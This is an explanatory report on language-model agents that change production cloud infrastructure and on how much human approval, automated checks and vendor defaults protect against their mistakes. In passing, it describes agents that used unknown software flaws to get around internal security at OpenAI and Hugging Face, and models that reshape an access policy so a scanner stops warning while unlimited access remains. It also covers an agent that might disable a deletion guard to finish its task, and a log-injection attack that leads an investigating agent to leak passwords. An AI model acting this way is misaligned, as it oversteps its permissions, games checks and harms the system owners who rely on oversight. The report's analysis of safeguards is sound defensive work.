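# AI agents that change production infrastructure, and what human review catches

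## How production systems are changed, approved and restored

Websites, payment systems and other online services depend on servers, databases, networks and access permissions. Companies often rent this infrastructure from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Engineers use the word "production" for the live systems that users depend on, as opposed to the test and staging copies where they try things out. They change production constantly. Some of these changes are new code, and many others are configuration changes, which are edits to a system's settings, permissions, capacity, routing or resources.

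Language model agents now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs a command or an edit, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next step. Agents write the files that tools use to build cloud systems, and they restart, resize and reconfigure live systems when something breaks. The usual safeguard is a person who approves each change before it takes effect. That person's ability to catch problems depends a good deal on what the screen shows at the time.

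### Infrastructure as code

An engineer can create a database by clicking through a cloud provider's web pages, but colleagues have no way to review those clicks. With infrastructure as code, engineers instead write text files that describe the servers, networks and permissions they want, and a tool builds what the files describe. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas write in *TerraProbe* (2026) that Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the dominant choice for teams that use several cloud providers.

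Terraform works in two steps, plan and apply. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step reads the current state of the real servers and databases, compares it with the configuration files, and lists the actions that would make the two match, without changing anything. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, the apply command by default prints a fresh plan and waits for confirmation before carrying it out. One confirmation covers every action in the plan. In the walkthrough in HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*, the operator types "yes" once and Terraform creates 14 resources.

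An operator can set Terraform to skip its approval prompt, and HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* notes that Terraform executes a saved plan file immediately, with no prompt. Teams use saved plans mainly in automated pipelines. The advantage is that Terraform performs exactly the actions that somebody approved, but the approval has to happen earlier and somewhere other than the prompt.

Terraform sets up machines and services, and another system, such as Kubernetes, often manages the programs that run on them. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines. An operator declares, for example, that a service should have five copies with a certain amount of memory each, and Kubernetes starts, stops and moves copies until the running system matches that declaration. Engineers and agents usually inspect and change the running system through a command-line tool called kubectl, whose commands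 normally take effect immediately.

### The path of a change

In a careful team, a configuration change begins as an edit to a separate copy of the files. The author then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version, and automated checks run. Alsaid and colleagues, who evaluate language models' repairs to Terraform files, order such checks from weak evidence to strong: a security scanner looks for known bad patterns, a validation command confirms that the file is well formed, Terraform produces a plan, and a program compares this plan with the one from before the edit.

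After the checks, a colleague reads the proposal and approves or rejects it. The pipeline applies the approved change, ideally to a small part of the system first (a staged rollout). Monitoring software then tracks error rates and response times. If these get worse, the team can return the system to its state before the change (a rollback).

An approved plan describes the system as it stood at the time of review, but the system can change before the plan is applied. HashiCorp warns that such changes can give the same edit a different effect, and advises teams to check the final plan again before applying it.

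### One line that replaces a database

Suppose a company keeps its orders in an unencrypted database on AWS. A security scanner flags it. The rule in KICS's *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted* (KICS is a scanner for infrastructure files) rates the problem as high severity and gives the remedy, which is to set one parameter to true. An engineer, or an agent with instructions to clear the scanner's findings, makes the obvious edit. The names below are invented, and the plus sign marks the new line:

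```
  resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    engine            = "postgres"
    allocated_storage = 100
+   storage_encrypted = true
  }
```

This looks like flipping a switch. But AWS can encrypt a database of this type only when it creates it, as AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* states, so Terraform has just one way to make the real database match the file: destroy it and create another. The plan would look roughly like this illustration, which follows Terraform's output format:

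```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-4F7K" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (38 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The words "forces replacement" and the symbol at the left show that the change will destroy the resource and then create its replacement. A hurried reader notices only that one setting goes from false to true, as the author promised, and that 38 attributes stay the same. The summary line counts one destruction, but in a larger plan it might read "14 to add, 9 to change, 3 to destroy", and two of the three might be temporary servers whose loss doesn't matter.

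The new database has the old one's name and settings but none of its data. AWS warns that when CloudFormation, its counterpart to Terraform, replaces a database, the data is lost unless somebody takes a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) beforehand. CloudFormation also deletes the old database's automated snapshots and keeps only manual ones, so a reviewer who counts on nightly backups may be relying on copies that the same operation will delete.

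A user of HashiCorp's forum described the same edit in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance` when trying to add `storage_encrypted`*. Terraform stopped with an error because the file also contained the setting `prevent_destroy = true`. The error message listed two ways to proceed, one of which was to disable this guard, and an agent that works through errors until its task is complete could do that. The file also contained `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which means Terraform makes no last copy of the database before deleting it. Because that line was already there, a display of recent edits might well leave it out in a longer file.

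Another forum user, gajalakshmi2901, reported losing an entire database after making small changes, such as choosing a different machine size, in *Terraform destroys everytime when I apply some changes to Aurora instance*. This is one person's account, and the cause is unclear. The first reply asked for the output of the Terraform plan.

The British government's website team publishes a playbook for safely encrypting an existing database, *Convert an unencrypted AWS RDS instance into an encrypted one*, last updated in March 2026. Engineers take the application offline, snapshot the database, make an encrypted copy of the snapshot, and then have Terraform rebuild the database from that copy, which involves one to two hours of downtime. The last edit in this procedure still forces Terraform to destroy and recreate the database, and the team tells readers to expect that in the plan, so a reviewer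 cannot just reject every plan that contains a replacement. The replacement is safe if the file names a good snapshot and nobody is still writing to the old database. Otherwise data can be lost, and the plan does not show whether anybody has switched the application off.

### Where an agent enters, and what a reviewer sees

Most of the tools share the loop described at the start of this section. As *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it for coding agents, the model proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. Anthropic divides the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Where a person steps into this loop depends on how a company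 uses the agent.

**Proposing a file change.** The agent edits the Terraform file and opens a pull request, as a human colleague would. The reviewer sees a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. For the orders database, the diff is a single added line containing the word "encrypted", which most reviewers would take for an improvement. The diff shows the intended change but not its consequence, which depends on the state of the live system and on AWS's rules, neither of which is in the file.

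Many pipelines attach the plan to the pull request, which helps reviewers a great deal in catching destruction but less in catching other faults. A plan can list a replacement without a visible reason. The person who posted *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created* had made a minor edit that did not touch the database, but the plan would rebuild it and did not show which setting was responsible. A plan can also look harmless when the configuration is still flawed. Alsaid and colleagues describe models that restructure an access policy so that the scanner no longer warns about unlimited access. The configuration passes the scan and Terraform produces a valid plan, but the unlimited access remains. A reviewer has to know what the warning was for to notice this.

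**Asking permission for single commands.** Agents that work in an engineer's terminal can pause before each action and ask a person to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode usually waits for a person's approval before it changes a file, executes a shell command or makes a network request. If the user switches to auto mode, a second model does the reviewing instead of a person. A typical request, in Anthropic's example, contains a short description, the command and a few options, including "yes", "no" and an option to stop asking about commands of that form.

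For the orders database, the command might be `terraform apply "tfplan"`, with a description such as "Apply the encryption setting". Neither the command nor the description shows that the database will be destroyed. That information is in the saved plan file, which HashiCorp notes is not human-readable, so the reviewer would have to run another command to print it or scroll back to find where the agent did so. Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt. An engineer who chooses to stop receiving approval requests for this form of command has also approved the next plan, whatever it contains.

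When a live service fails, an agent can attempt remediation, an action on the running system intended to end the failure, such as a restart, a rollback or a higher memory limit. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running) can do this with or without human approval. In review mode, according to Microsoft's documentation, the agent might report that high memory use is slowing a service, propose a restart, warn that it will cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and wait for someone to approve it. In autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards. Microsoft says that commands that only read information run without approval in either mode.

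A newly created Microsoft agent starts in review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode, even though the Microsoft page that describes these defaults recommends review for production incidents. Microsoft advises watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then letting it act alone on the patterns that people consistently approve. Microsoft also blocks delete operations outright, and many teams have the agent write its findings into a work item for a person to act on.

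A reviewer of an incident action sees a diagnosis, a command and perhaps an estimate of the downtime. The command is usually easier to judge than the diagnosis. If a memory leak caused the slowness, a restart will return memory use to normal for a few hours, and a report that it is "now normal" will be accurate but misleading. In autonomous mode, people may read only that report.

### What there is to measure

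Whether approval protects production systems depends on a few quantities. Researchers can measure each one separately, then combine them to estimate how much lasting harm to expect from a given degree of autonomy.

One is how often a proposed change is wrong. A change can be wrong in different ways. The file can be badly formed, it can be well formed but useless, or it can do what the user asked and also something else, as the encryption edit did.

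Another question is how often automated checks stop a wrong change. The database example is encouraging. Terraform can export a plan in a form that other programs can read, and HashiCorp shows that a replacement appears there as a "delete" followed by a "create". A short script could block any plan that pairs those words with a database, as reliably at the end of a long day as in the morning. It would also block the last step of the British playbook, so somebody would need the power to override it, and those cases would still depend on a person's judgement.

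The reviewer detection rate is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer notices before they take effect. This rate depends on which faulty changes are counted. If automated checks have already removed the crude mistakes, the ones that reach a person are harder to spot than the average mistake, so a detection rate from a study without such checks will probably overstate the share that the reviewer catches.

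A team can roll back many settings by putting the old value back and applying again, but this would not restore the orders database. AWS does not let anyone turn encryption off on an existing database, so if the team deletes the new line and applies the file, Terraform will plan a second replacement, which would destroy any orders that have come in since the first. The team can recover the data only from a surviving snapshot. Ji and colleagues list other operations that cannot be cleanly undone, such as a command that deletes a release tag or locks an account out.

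The severity of a mistake also depends on its blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users it can harm. Ji and colleagues also use the term for irreversibility, but it is better to keep the two separate. Restarting every server at once affects all users for a minute or so, while deleting one small customer's records affects very few people but is permanent if there is no backup.

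Companies mostly do not record these quantities separately. Many track the change failure rate, the share of production changes that cause a degradation needing repair. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines it for the research programme DORA as the ratio of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a quick corrective change. The rate is useful because it comes from real production systems. But it combines the quality of the authors, the checks and the reviewers, so readers cannot tell from a low rate which of them is responsible. It also leaves out damage that nobody has noticed yet. An access policy that still grants unlimited permissions causes no outage, so the change that left it in place counts as a success.

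## Three views on when an agent may change production without approval

Engineers disagree about how much a system's safety should depend on the person who approves changes. Some want a person to approve everything an agent does to a live system. Others want agents to handle failures themselves and call a person only when they get stuck. A third group thinks "acting without approval" is too broad to argue about, since it covers both reading a log and deleting a database. They want a separate rule for each kind of action.

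All three camps let agents read production data, and even the best-known advocates of agents as first responders have a person merge most fixes. The camps disagree mainly about actions that take effect immediately on a running system, especially during an outage, when waiting for a person can prolong the disruption.

### A person approves every production change

The reasoning behind requiring approval for every change is much older than language models. Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a dangerous action alone. Armed forces apply this rule to nuclear weapons, and banks apply it to vaults. Separation of duties, a rule from accounting, forbids the person who prepares a payment from also authorising it. Software teams follow the same principle when they require a colleague's approval before a change goes live. The second person helps even if they are no more skilled than the first,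 because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

If an engineer starts an agent and its change goes live unread, one person has changed production alone, possibly without knowing what changed. People can want approval for every change without believing that agents are worse than engineers. If a company requires even its best engineer to get a review before changing the payment system, it has no obvious reason to exempt agents.

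AWS applies separation of duties to DevOps Agent, its agent for investigating and repairing failures. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, gives AWS's list of operations that the agent refuses even when its permissions allow them and an operator has approved them. The agent won't delete resources, because AWS wants operators to do that themselves with their own credentials. It won't change permissions boundaries, which cap what an account can do, because those caps constrain the agent. It also won't pass an access role to another service, because it could then use that service to do things it can't do directly.

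The other main reason to require approval is accountability. When a change breaks something, managers and customers want to know who decided on it, and a person who approved the change can explain the decision and answer for it. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, argues that companies need a durable record of every agent action, including the inputs, the policies in effect, the model version, the hypotheses the agent rejected and the outcome, because risk officers and regulators will ask for these. This is a good argument for keeping records but only a partial one for approval, since investigators could use the record whether or not anyone had approved the action. Approval adds a person who accepted responsibility for the change before it caused any damage.

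A reviewer may also know things that an agent doesn't. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but weak at telling causes from correlations. If that still holds for newer models, many proposals will combine excellent evidence with the wrong explanation, and a reviewer who remembers how the system failed last year may notice the mistake.

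Companies have kept or tightened approval requirements as they use agents more. AWS reportedly began requiring a second reviewer for production access after an outage involving Kiro, its coding agent. At Anthropic, Claude is the first responder when the systems that build, test and deploy code fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but every change still has a named human owner and needs approval before it merges.

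Even so, approval to merge doesn't cover everything that changes production. Malhotra's team puts most new code behind feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on for some or all users. After a person approves the code, a separate agent, running with Malhotra's own permissions, watches the measurements and automatically adjusts how many users get it. Anyone who wants a person to approve every production change would have to object to this, but few companies seem to be that strict.

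### Agents respond first and call a person when stuck

At many companies, engineers take turns being on call, reachable day and night in case something breaks. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that this arrangement exists because human attention is scarce. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, and they write instructions for common failures so that everyone can use one expert's knowledge. Tane describes alert fatigue, the decline in people's response as alerts pile up, as "a rationing mechanism for eyeballs" rather than a flaw that better thresholds would fix.

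Tane thinks agents have removed the scarcity. They can investigate an alert at almost no cost, so a team should want many more alerts, including ones for weak signals, such as slow responses getting 3% slower or a queue deviating slightly from its weekly pattern. Agents would close the false alarms with their reasoning attached, investigate the real ones, fix what they can, and page an engineer with the evidence already assembled when they find something new to them. Tane also says that agents now write most code, so production changes faster than before, while people still work out by hand what broke. Tane therefore expects that a team that keeps engineers as first responders will be able to build only as fast as it can make repairs.

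The same agents would also examine changes before they merge. An agent could check live traffic to see whether a database migration will lock a table that customers are using. It could do this for every change without getting tired.

Tane founded a company, Polylane, on this premise, so the essay is partly a sales pitch. But its suggested starting point is modest. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the monitoring data, and has it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion the agent had not. This would test the agent's diagnoses fairly well, but not its repairs, because it makes none.

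Tane is less clear about whether a person must approve every fix. Tane writes that the only valid output of an investigation is a diff, and that the engineer's job is to "say yes or no". But the flow chart in the same essay ends in "automation or pull request", so at least some fixes would go ahead without an engineer's approval.

Other supporters are more explicit that simple faults don't need human approval. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, asks "Why wait for a human?" about problems such as a full disk or a memory leak, and notes that Facebook's automatic system has safely rebooted servers for years. But the remediator that LeadDev describes executes predefined actions, so its record provides little evidence about the safety of a language model that can choose any command.

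The practical attraction is faster recovery. At Anthropic, the median wait for Claude's first analysis of an incident is 14 minutes, and its quickest reports identify the root cause in four minutes or less. These figures measure time to diagnosis rather than recovery, and Anthropic doesn't compare them with how long its engineers took before. In one case, a colleague reported at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced this to a feature flag that somebody had turned on that morning. Malhotra had the colleague turn it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

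LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing feature flags, has built something close to Tane's loop. Salem (2026), in *Stories from the Factory Floor*, describes three agents that turn an alert into a proposed fix:

- A triage agent reads the logs and the state of recent deployments. If it rates the problem as real and actionable with medium or high confidence, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
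- A validator agent checks the plan and its evidence against the original alert, and can approve it, rewrite it, or reject it and send it to a person.
- An implementation agent makes the approved change in a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it. It can only open pull requests in code repositories that the team has listed.

Ambiguous, unsafe or recurring fixes go into a separate "Waiting" column with a comment on what a person should check. Salem writes that passing work between the agents was harder than getting any one of them to reason well. In the first version, an emoji in a chat thread was supposed to trigger the next agent, but it often failed to, and the whole process then stalled and left no record. Five alerts about one error could also produce five nearly identical pull requests for an engineer to read, so the team added checks for duplicates.

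The validator is meant to work like a two-person rule, with an agent in place of the second person. It separates finding the problem from approving the repair, which probably catches some overconfident plans. But Salem runs triage and validation on the same class of model, so both agents may share blind spots that two engineers with different experience would not. Salem gives no figures for how many fixes turned out right or how often the validator rejected a plan. The setup also complicates accountability, because an engineer had to authorise the connection to GitHub and the agents' pull requests appear under that engineer's name.

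Nawaz Dhandala, who founded the monitoring company OneUptime, goes about as far as Tane. In the November podcast *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), Dhandala was willing to put an agent on call, but would not have been six months earlier. The agent would investigate and write a fix while the engineer slept, then wake the engineer to merge it. The host, Darin Pope, was not ready to do that. Pope doubts that in the next few years agents will be able to fix problems and ship the fixes with no person involved. If a missing value causes a crash, he worries, an agent may just add a check for it, which would stop the crash but leave nobody knowing why the value was missing.

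An engineer woken at 3 a.m. to merge a fix may also be a weak safeguard if the code is unfamiliar. Dhandala's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it.

### Hochstein's objection

Hochstein, who writes about reliability and incidents, responded to Tane's essay the day after it appeared, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein treats an agent on call as an automatic control system, because running a service means taking actions that keep it in a healthy state. Ashby's law holds that a controller must be more complex the more system states it has to handle. Hochstein accepts that this counts in favour of agents, since they are complex enough to handle many different failures.

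But an added control system also makes the whole system harder for people to understand. This hardly matters until the automation meets a state it can't handle, when people have to make sense of both the failure and the automation's behaviour. Hochstein cites the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the unexpected behaviour of complex automation contributed to the crashes.

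Hochstein also draws on a talk by OpenAI at the security conference Black Hat, about agents whose behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security and finish their work. Hochstein stresses that they pursued their goals by means no reasonable colleague would have chosen, which wasn't really a mistake of the usual kind. More capable models may become harder to predict.

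Hochstein therefore predicts that some teams will follow Tane's proposal and give agents permission to act without a person, and that the agents will handle many routine failures well. When a complicated failure occurs, Tane expects the agent to page someone, but Hochstein expects it to try a repair that makes things worse, and perhaps to try several more. The engineers who eventually join will face a problem that was already too hard for the agents and that the agents' attempts have since changed. They may also have to work against agents that are still issuing commands.

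Hochstein is making a forecast and doesn't describe a production outage that has gone this way. Still, the forecast reveals a real gap in Tane's argument. Tane's essay covers agents that can fix a problem and agents that know they can't, but not agents that wrongly believe they can.

Tane's design contains a partial answer. If every fix is a pull request that waits for a person, an agent can't make a series of failed repairs on a live system. LaunchDarkly's agents also stop at the pull request. But waiting loses some of the speed that made the proposal attractive, because an outage at 3 a.m. lasts until somebody wakes up and reads the fix. A team could instead limit the number of attempts and suspend the agent's write access as soon as a person joins the incident. That should keep the agent and the person from working against each other, but it wouldn't prevent the first bad repair.

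### Rules that depend on the action

The team that runs Kiro's serving systems has argued for separate rules in some detail. Somarouthu, in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that picks up a ticket when an alarm fires, works out whether the problem is real and whom it affects, and posts its findings. It completes about 250 investigations in a typical month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. In one investigation, an alarm on a new model looked like a general capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to its request's routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers. This pointed to uneven quotas and exposed a hidden bug in another system.

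Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, which are safe and reversible, and concludes that the team can put controls on the rest. Somarouthu also writes that "there is no single autonomy setting." In the same week, the engineers told the agent to stop asking permission to draft a code change, because the later review of that change is the approval, and told it never to resolve a ticket or change a ticket's severity, which only people may do. Closing a ticket is technically a tiny edit, but it can stop everyone else from looking at the problem.

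The team doesn't rely on the agent to follow these instructions. Unattended sessions start with read-only credentials, a request for administrator rights returns an error, and each credential works for one session and one declared task. The agent increasingly drafts repairs as well, but a person must review every one.

The 96.9% figure is useful, but it counts calls, and one destructive write can do more harm than thousands of reads. It also comes from an agent that starts with read-only access, so it partly reflects the team's restrictions. An agent with permission to make repairs would presumably write more often.

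Even an agent that changes nothing directly can spread mistakes through what people read. One outdated line in a reference document led the Kiro agent to repeat an error in several tickets before anyone noticed. Another time, interrupted sessions saved raw ticket comments as lessons, and later sessions treated them as established advice. The team now checks the format of lessons before saving them and prunes the collection every night.

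In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) draw the line between diagnosis and prescription. ARGUS is an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reads data from a Kubernetes system through read-only connections and posts a suspected cause, the evidence and recommended fixes to a chat channel. The researchers created ten faults in a test system, such as a missing container image and a full storage volume, and had the agent diagnose each one. Two raters scored the results, and a practising on-call engineer settled disagreements. The researchers also interviewed six on-call engineers at the partner company.

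ARGUS named the correct root cause in all ten cases, although the raters judged that two diagnoses only partly met their standard of correctness. Seven sets of recommended fixes were concrete enough to carry out, one partly was, and two failed. In one failure, the agent told the engineer to look for a missing image in Amazon's registry when the image came from Docker Hub. In the other, it recommended general connection checks that would not have addressed the faults it had diagnosed.

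All six engineers used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned its proposed fixes. One would have trusted ARGUS fully if it had left them out. None proposed full autonomy. They wanted to extend trust gradually, starting with a list of permitted commands, then changes that can only restrict access, and workflows in which a person approves before anything runs. Senja and colleagues conclude that designers should treat proposing commands as a separate function that someone must explicitly authorise.

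The interviews support this conclusion better than the scores do. Eight of the ten diagnoses and seven of the ten sets of fixes fully met the standard, a negligible difference in so small a sample, though only fixes failed outright. The researchers ran each case once, at one company, with a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Even if fixes were as accurate as diagnoses, engineers might reasonably distrust them more, because a wrong command can do damage while a wrong explanation mostly wastes time.

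Sorting actions into reads and writes also has problems. Budichenko (2026), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, describes how an attacker could make an application write a malicious instruction into its log. An agent investigating the incident reads the log, follows the instruction and leaks passwords or customer data. Read-only access to the infrastructure wouldn't prevent this if the agent can also send messages. The risk of a write isn't always clear from its type, either. The edit that encrypts the orders database looks like a change to one setting, but it destroys the database. A team that wants different rules for different actions needs to classify them by their effect on the live system, which requires something like the Terraform plan, not just a list of command names.

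### What AWS and Microsoft set as defaults

AWS's DevOps Agent requires an operator's approval for every change. When an alert or ticket comes in, the agent investigates on its own and proposes a plan to limit the damage, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. In older guidance, AWS told customers to give the agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, AWS added the ability to make changes but left it off by default. According to Takayama, a customer must register a role for the agent and turn on agent actions, and an operator must still approve every write.

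AWS's ready-made permissions policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows almost any action on any resource outside the services that manage accounts, identities and credentials. AWS treats these permissions as an upper limit. Before making a change, the agent pauses to request approval, and AWS's *ApprovalAction* specifies that the operator's answer includes that request's identifier. After approval, the agent gets temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains.

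Takayama tried this on two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, the agent found a missing firewall rule and proposed restoring it, but the operation wasn't on AWS's list, so the agent couldn't do it even though the role allowed it. In the second, it proposed adding a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. Each approval covers one operation, which is much narrower than approving a whole Terraform plan. In an AWS walkthrough for fixes in code, Kiro writes the change and opens a pull request, a developer approves it, and a pipeline deploys it.

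These defaults date from late August. On 1 December 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a new AWS announcement, so the defaults may already be changing.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is harder to classify. In October 2025 Microsoft promised that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval". New incident response plans now start in autonomous mode, and Microsoft says scheduled tasks do too. The agent-wide review setting applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own, so a customer who sees "Review" on the main settings page could still have an incident plan that lets the agent act without approval.

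Even in autonomous mode, Microsoft's agent asks a user for temporary access when it lacks permission for a write, so a customer who grants only read permissions gets an approval step in any mode. Review mode, however, covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post to Microsoft Teams without approval unless the customer adds separate rules, and Budichenko's attack would need this sort of outlet.

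Microsoft's advice is closer to the action-by-action view than its defaults are. It recommends review for production incidents and security alerts, and autonomy for test systems, health checks and cost reports. It calls the move from review to autonomy "graduated trust". But a customer who accepts the default for a new production incident plan gets the agent-first arrangement.

### The facts on which the views depend

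Much of this disagreement comes down to the error and detection rates introduced earlier, which combine into a rough test of when approval is worth its cost. Let *p* be the share of an agent's proposed changes that are wrong, *c* the share of those that automated checks stop, and *d* the share of the remaining faulty changes that a reviewer notices. Let *L* be the average loss from a faulty change that goes through, after the team has undone what it can, and *W* the cost of waiting for approval. If reviewers never reject good changes, approval is worth having when

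*p* × (1 − *c*) × *d* × *L* > *W*

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of an agent's repairs are wrong, checks stop half of those, and reviewers notice 40% of the rest. Approval then prevents two bad repairs in every hundred. If each approval prolongs an outage by 15 minutes, a hundred approvals add 25 hours of outage, so a bad repair has to do as much harm as 12.5 hours of outage to justify the wait. Restarting the wrong service rarely does that much harm, but destroying a database with no snapshot easily could, so the same error rates can justify approval for some actions and not others. For a planned edit on a quiet afternoon, *W* is little more than a reviewer's time, so approval is much easier to justify.

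The calculation misses an important part of Hochstein's objection because it treats losses as independent of how routine the incident is. If agents make their worst repairs in the strangest incidents, when the damage is also greatest and people find it hardest to take over, an average from routine failures will make autonomy look safer than it is.

The agent's error rate matters to all three views, but the relevant rate is how often its repairs are wrong. Most of the encouraging numbers from Anthropic and the Kiro team measure how quickly agents diagnose problems. An agent that finds the cause nine times in ten and then picks a suitable command only seven times in ten is excellent at diagnosis but still risky to let make repairs.

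Approval is most open to challenge on how often reviewers catch faults. Budichenko's slides assert that this kind of human oversight "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions. AWS concedes that teams under pressure approve reviews without examining them thoroughly, though it says this while introducing its own automated reviewer. *ARGUS* offers a small piece of direct evidence. Both raters gave the agent's output full marks on four scores, which the on-call engineer then lowered for faults that an experienced responder would have noticed. The raters missed these faults even though they had a written standard and no outage to deal with. Having a second person check may therefore help little unless that person knows the system.

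Detection rates alone aren't enough to determine how approval affects actual failures. Authors may take more care when they expect a colleague to read their work, or less because they expect the colleague to catch mistakes. Slow approval can also lead teams to bundle many edits into one large change that nobody can review properly. Determining which effect is larger would require comparing failure rates with and without prior approval.

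The more faulty changes automated systems can detect and undo, the fewer a reviewer has to catch. In LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026), an engineer recalls shipping a bug in what looked like a routine cleanup. The company's system detected it and rolled it back automatically before the vast majority of users saw it. The system only had to detect that something had got worse and restore a working version, which it could do without diagnosing the bug. If most faulty changes are like this one, prior approval adds delay but little safety. If many are like the orders database, where the old state no longer exists, only a check before the change is useful.

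## How reliable agent-written configuration files are

The value of human approval depends first on how often an agent's changes are wrong. A configuration file can be wrong in at least four ways. It may fail to parse, because the tool can't read it or doesn't recognise a setting. It may parse but fail to deploy, because the cloud provider refuses to build what it describes. It may deploy but build something other than what the user asked for. Or it may do what the user asked but leave the system open to attack.

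A configuration file can be checked for whether it parses, deploys, does what the user asked, and is secure. These checks get harder in roughly that order. A program can check in seconds whether a file parses, and a trial deployment usually shows within minutes whether it deploys. Checking a file against the request requires somebody to write down exactly what the user wanted, and there is no agreed standard for security.

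A change can also pass all four tests and still destroy data, as the edit that encrypts the orders database does. Researchers who test models on configuration files mostly have them build new systems in empty test accounts, or deploy nothing at all. These experiments involve no existing data, so their results are of little use for judging the risk of data loss.

### Getting a file to deploy

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested deployment by sending files to AWS. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks, each pairing a plain-language description of infrastructure with a CloudFormation template known to deploy. A program, IaCGen, gives the description to a model and puts the resulting file through a formatting check, a check against CloudFormation's rules and a real deployment in an otherwise empty account. If the file fails,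 IaCGen returns feedback to the model for another attempt. The feedback names only the kind of error for the first two failures at a given check, then includes the full error message for the next four.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 from Anthropic, and two DeepSeek models. The table shows the share of tasks for which each model produced a deployable file within a given number of attempts.

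| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Average of six models | 24.6% | 51.6% | 70.7% | 74.8% |

On the first attempt, even the best models got only slightly more than half of the smallest templates right, and the average success rate on the largest was 12.8%. Feedback tripled the average success rate, mostly because of the full error messages. The paper's headline figures are higher, at more than 90% for every model and 98% for the two Claude models, but they include hints from a cloud engineer who had the correct template. One hint gave the exact address range to add to a network. Agents normally work in a loop without such hints, so the last column is probably the best guide to what agents built on these models could do.

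Passing the rule check was weak evidence that a file would deploy, because 42.7% of the files that passed then failed on AWS. The most common error, though, was a missing parameter value, such as the name of a login key or an existing network. Missing values also accounted for 346 of 413 failed plans for Terraform files in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026). Engineers may leave such values blank on purpose in reusable templates, so many of these files were unfinished rather than wrong.

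At a real company, an agent could often look up the missing value, but it could also invent one. Some models in the DPIaC-Eval tests invented values, and AWS rejected the ones that didn't refer to anything that existed. An invented value that happened to match a real network would have deployed.

### Doing what the user asked

To test whether files matched the request, Zhang and colleagues had an expert list the resources and settings that a correct answer needs for 51 randomly chosen tasks. Of the models' final files, 58.8% contained all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and 25.2% had both. The test is strict, since a file that met the request with a different design could fail it. But IaCGen accepts anything that AWS will build, so it is unsurprising that many files deployed without matching the request. The researchers don't report how well the first attempts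 matched the requests, so the repeated corrections may have improved or worsened the match.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap. The study used 458 Terraform tasks from an older benchmark, IaC-Eval, and a program that imitates AWS, and compared each valid file with rules that express the user's request. Without help, the model succeeded on 27.1% of the tasks. When the researchers added relevant documentation to the prompt, 75.3% of the files were technically valid and 62.6% were both valid and what the user wanted. That suggests roughly one valid file in six didn't do what the user asked. Documentation mainly fixed technical errors, and the match with users' requests stopped improving.

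The IaC-Eval benchmark first had to be repaired, because only 59% of its reference answers produced a valid Terraform plan and some of its rules for checking requests also failed. Low scores in earlier papers that used the benchmark may therefore partly reflect these faults.

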